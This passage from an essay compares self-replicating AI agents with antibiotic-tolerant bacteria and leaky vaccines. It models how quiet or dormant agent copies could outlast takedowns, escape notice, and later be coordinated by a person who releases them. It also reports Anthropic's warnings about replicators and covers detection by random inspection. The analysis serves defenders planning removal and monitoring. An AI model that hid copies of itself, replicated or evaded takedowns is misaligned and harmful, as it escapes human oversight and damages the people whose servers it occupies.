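Survivors of a takedown may also adapt to the next one. In *Antibiotic tolerance facilitates the evolution of resistance*, Levin-Reisman, Ronin and colleagues (2017) exposed 14 cultures of *E. coli* to the antibiotic ampicillin every day, with time to grow between doses. After three or four cycles, most bacteria in the cultures they tracked had become tolerant, meaning they survived the dose by staying dormant longer, as in Fridman's experiment. Resistance, which lets bacteria grow at a higher concentration of the drug, appeared after 7 to 17 cycles. Eventually 11 of the 14 cultures could withstand at least seven times the concentration that had stopped their ancestors.

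Sequencing showed that resistance had arisen in bacteria that were already tolerant. Tolerance tends to appear first because many mutations can lengthen dormancy. The resistance mutations were rarer and gave only partial protection, so a resistant cell without tolerance would usually have died. The researchers calculated that, without tolerance, resistance would have needed more than 100 cycles to become established. In *Effect of tolerance on the evolution of antibiotic resistance under drug combinations*, Liu, Gefen and colleagues (2020) found that tolerance also preceded resistance in *Staphylococcus aureus* from patients under treatment.

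Dormant agents could similarly give a lineage more chances to find a way around a defence. Suppose each survivor of a sweep has a 0.1% chance of finding one before the next sweep. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% with 100 survivors and 63% with 1,000. A defender could also overlook dormant copies by checking only whether a takedown still worked on running ones, much as clinics routinely test bacteria for resistance but not for tolerance.

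The experiment used one antibiotic on a regular schedule, at doses high enough to prevent full resistance from arising in a single step. At lower doses, resistance can take over without tolerance. If agents could work out a solution on purpose, a lineage would need only one surviving copy, so a large dormant population would matter less.

### A vaccine that let deadly strains spread

Some defences protect the host without stopping the parasite. In *Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens*, Read, Baigent and colleagues (2015) tested such a vaccine against Marek's disease, a viral infection of chickens. They infected groups of 20 chicks, some vaccinated and some not, with one of five strains. Among unvaccinated birds, the mildest strain killed 60% over two months, while the two deadliest killed all of them within 10 days, before the birds had shed much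 virus. Vaccinated birds survived far longer and shed much more of the deadliest strains.

The team then housed ten infected birds with ten healthy, unvaccinated ones. The two deadliest strains infected none of the healthy birds when the infected birds were unvaccinated, but infected and killed all of them when the infected birds were vaccinated. A third strain, which took six days longer to kill all its unvaccinated hosts, infected every healthy bird in both cases, so a small reduction in deadliness was enough for the virus to spread from unvaccinated birds.

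Some kinds of removal can lower the harm done per copy, but defenses that only repair damage could raise it. If a provider's software automatically repaired its servers but left the agents running, copies that would otherwise have wrecked their own host could survive and spread to servers without that protection.

Read and colleagues say their data do not show that vaccination caused deadlier strains to evolve. Farming changed in other ways, and chickens raised for meat now live half as long, which could also favour strains that kill faster. Bull and Antia (2022), in *Which 'imperfect vaccines' encourage the evolution of higher virulence?*, add that the original theory relied heavily on one form of tradeoff and left out some ways a virus could evolve. The review *Livestock disease resilience* describes a later experiment in which unvaccinated birds were less likely to fall ill if the infected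 birds they lived with were vaccinated. A leaky vaccine can therefore help a deadly strain persist and still reduce illness in a flock.

The comparison with agents holds only where harming the host stops the agent from copying itself further. An agent that damaged a server after moving to another would lose little, and one that defrauded strangers might not harm its host at all.

### Slow copiers as a warning

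In October 2026, Anthropic said the rise of slow replicators would be "a bellwether for more aggressive, faster ones", according to The Indian Express' *AI could 'self-replicate' and hijack internet, warns Anthropic*. It expects these faster replicators to break into better-defended machines or steal the keys that give access to commercial models.

That would be a useful warning only if people noticed the slow ones. They might notice Anthropic's replicators, because large file transfers could reveal them, but these replicators might not be very slow. Digital Trends reports a doubling time of roughly a day, faster than the fast lineage in the example, although The Herald says each copy would take days. A population that was slow because it was hiding would give no such signal, so a lack of sightings would be weak evidence that none existed.

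Anthropic also thinks a more realistic worst case would combine different models, types of hardware and ways of copying. No single fix would remove such a mixture. Its conspicuous copies might lead defenders to the quiet ones, or might take up all the defenders' attention.

Other experts think people are the more immediate threat. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, told the news agency AFP that the biggest current danger was people using AI to improve their hacking, and cautioned that nobody had independently verified Anthropic's work. An expert quoted by Live Science makes a similar point about attackers. Anthropic's tests support this view, since no other open model completed the copying sequence without help from the much larger GLM-5.2, according to Tom's Hardware.

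This is a good reason to put current human attacks first, but it doesn't settle whether a slow population would be worse than a fast one. Human attacks and hidden populations may also overlap. A person could release a self-copying lineage, as Palisade's researchers did in their test, and later tell its copies when to act together. That would remove one of the main obstacles to a hidden population becoming active.

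### What different kinds of removal leave behind

Defenders' takedowns would influence which copies survive. Takedowns triggered by activity favour copies that replicate slowly, which may be an improvement if people can still find them. But takedowns that catch only conspicuous copies can leave a hidden population that keeps growing.

Suppose a population has 900 conspicuous copies and 100 quiet ones. In each period, the conspicuous copies multiply by 1.8 and then lose half their number, while the quiet ones multiply by 1.2 and then lose 5%. After ten periods there are about 314 conspicuous copies and 371 quiet ones. The total has fallen by less than a third and has been rising since the eighth period, but a defender who could see only the conspicuous copies would think the population had shrunk by almost two-thirds.

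A rise in the share of copying that is hidden doesn't prove that agents are evolving to hide, because better defences can also raise it. Suppose each agent makes one copy of itself before defenders can recognise the agent and three afterwards. If defenders prevent 90% of the later copying, the share of copies made before recognition rises from 25% to 77%, although the agents haven't changed. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* describes the same effect in epidemics, where better control of people with clear symptoms raises the share of infections that come from people with few symptoms.

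Changing the method of removal can take away the advantage of dormancy. *Modulating the evolutionary trajectory of tolerance using antibiotics with different metabolic dependencies* describes exposing *E. coli* to one of five antibiotics for six hours a day. Tolerance evolved under the two drugs that depend strongly on an active metabolism to kill, but not under the three that depend on it only weakly. For agents, stopping only the running process would be closer to using a strongly dependent drug, while closing an account and deleting its stored files would be closer to using a weakly dependent one.

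Random inspections could restore some of the lost warning, because they don't depend on a copy doing anything suspicious. Suppose 100,000 out of two million devices each hold one copy, and inspectors can recognise a copy when they examine its device. A random sample of 100 devices would have a 99% chance of including at least one copy. If there were only 1,000 copies, the same sample would have a 5% chance, and inspectors would need to examine about 6,000 devices for a 95% chance. A hosting company could take such a sample from its own servers, but nobody has the authority to inspect a random sample of the world's TV boxes.
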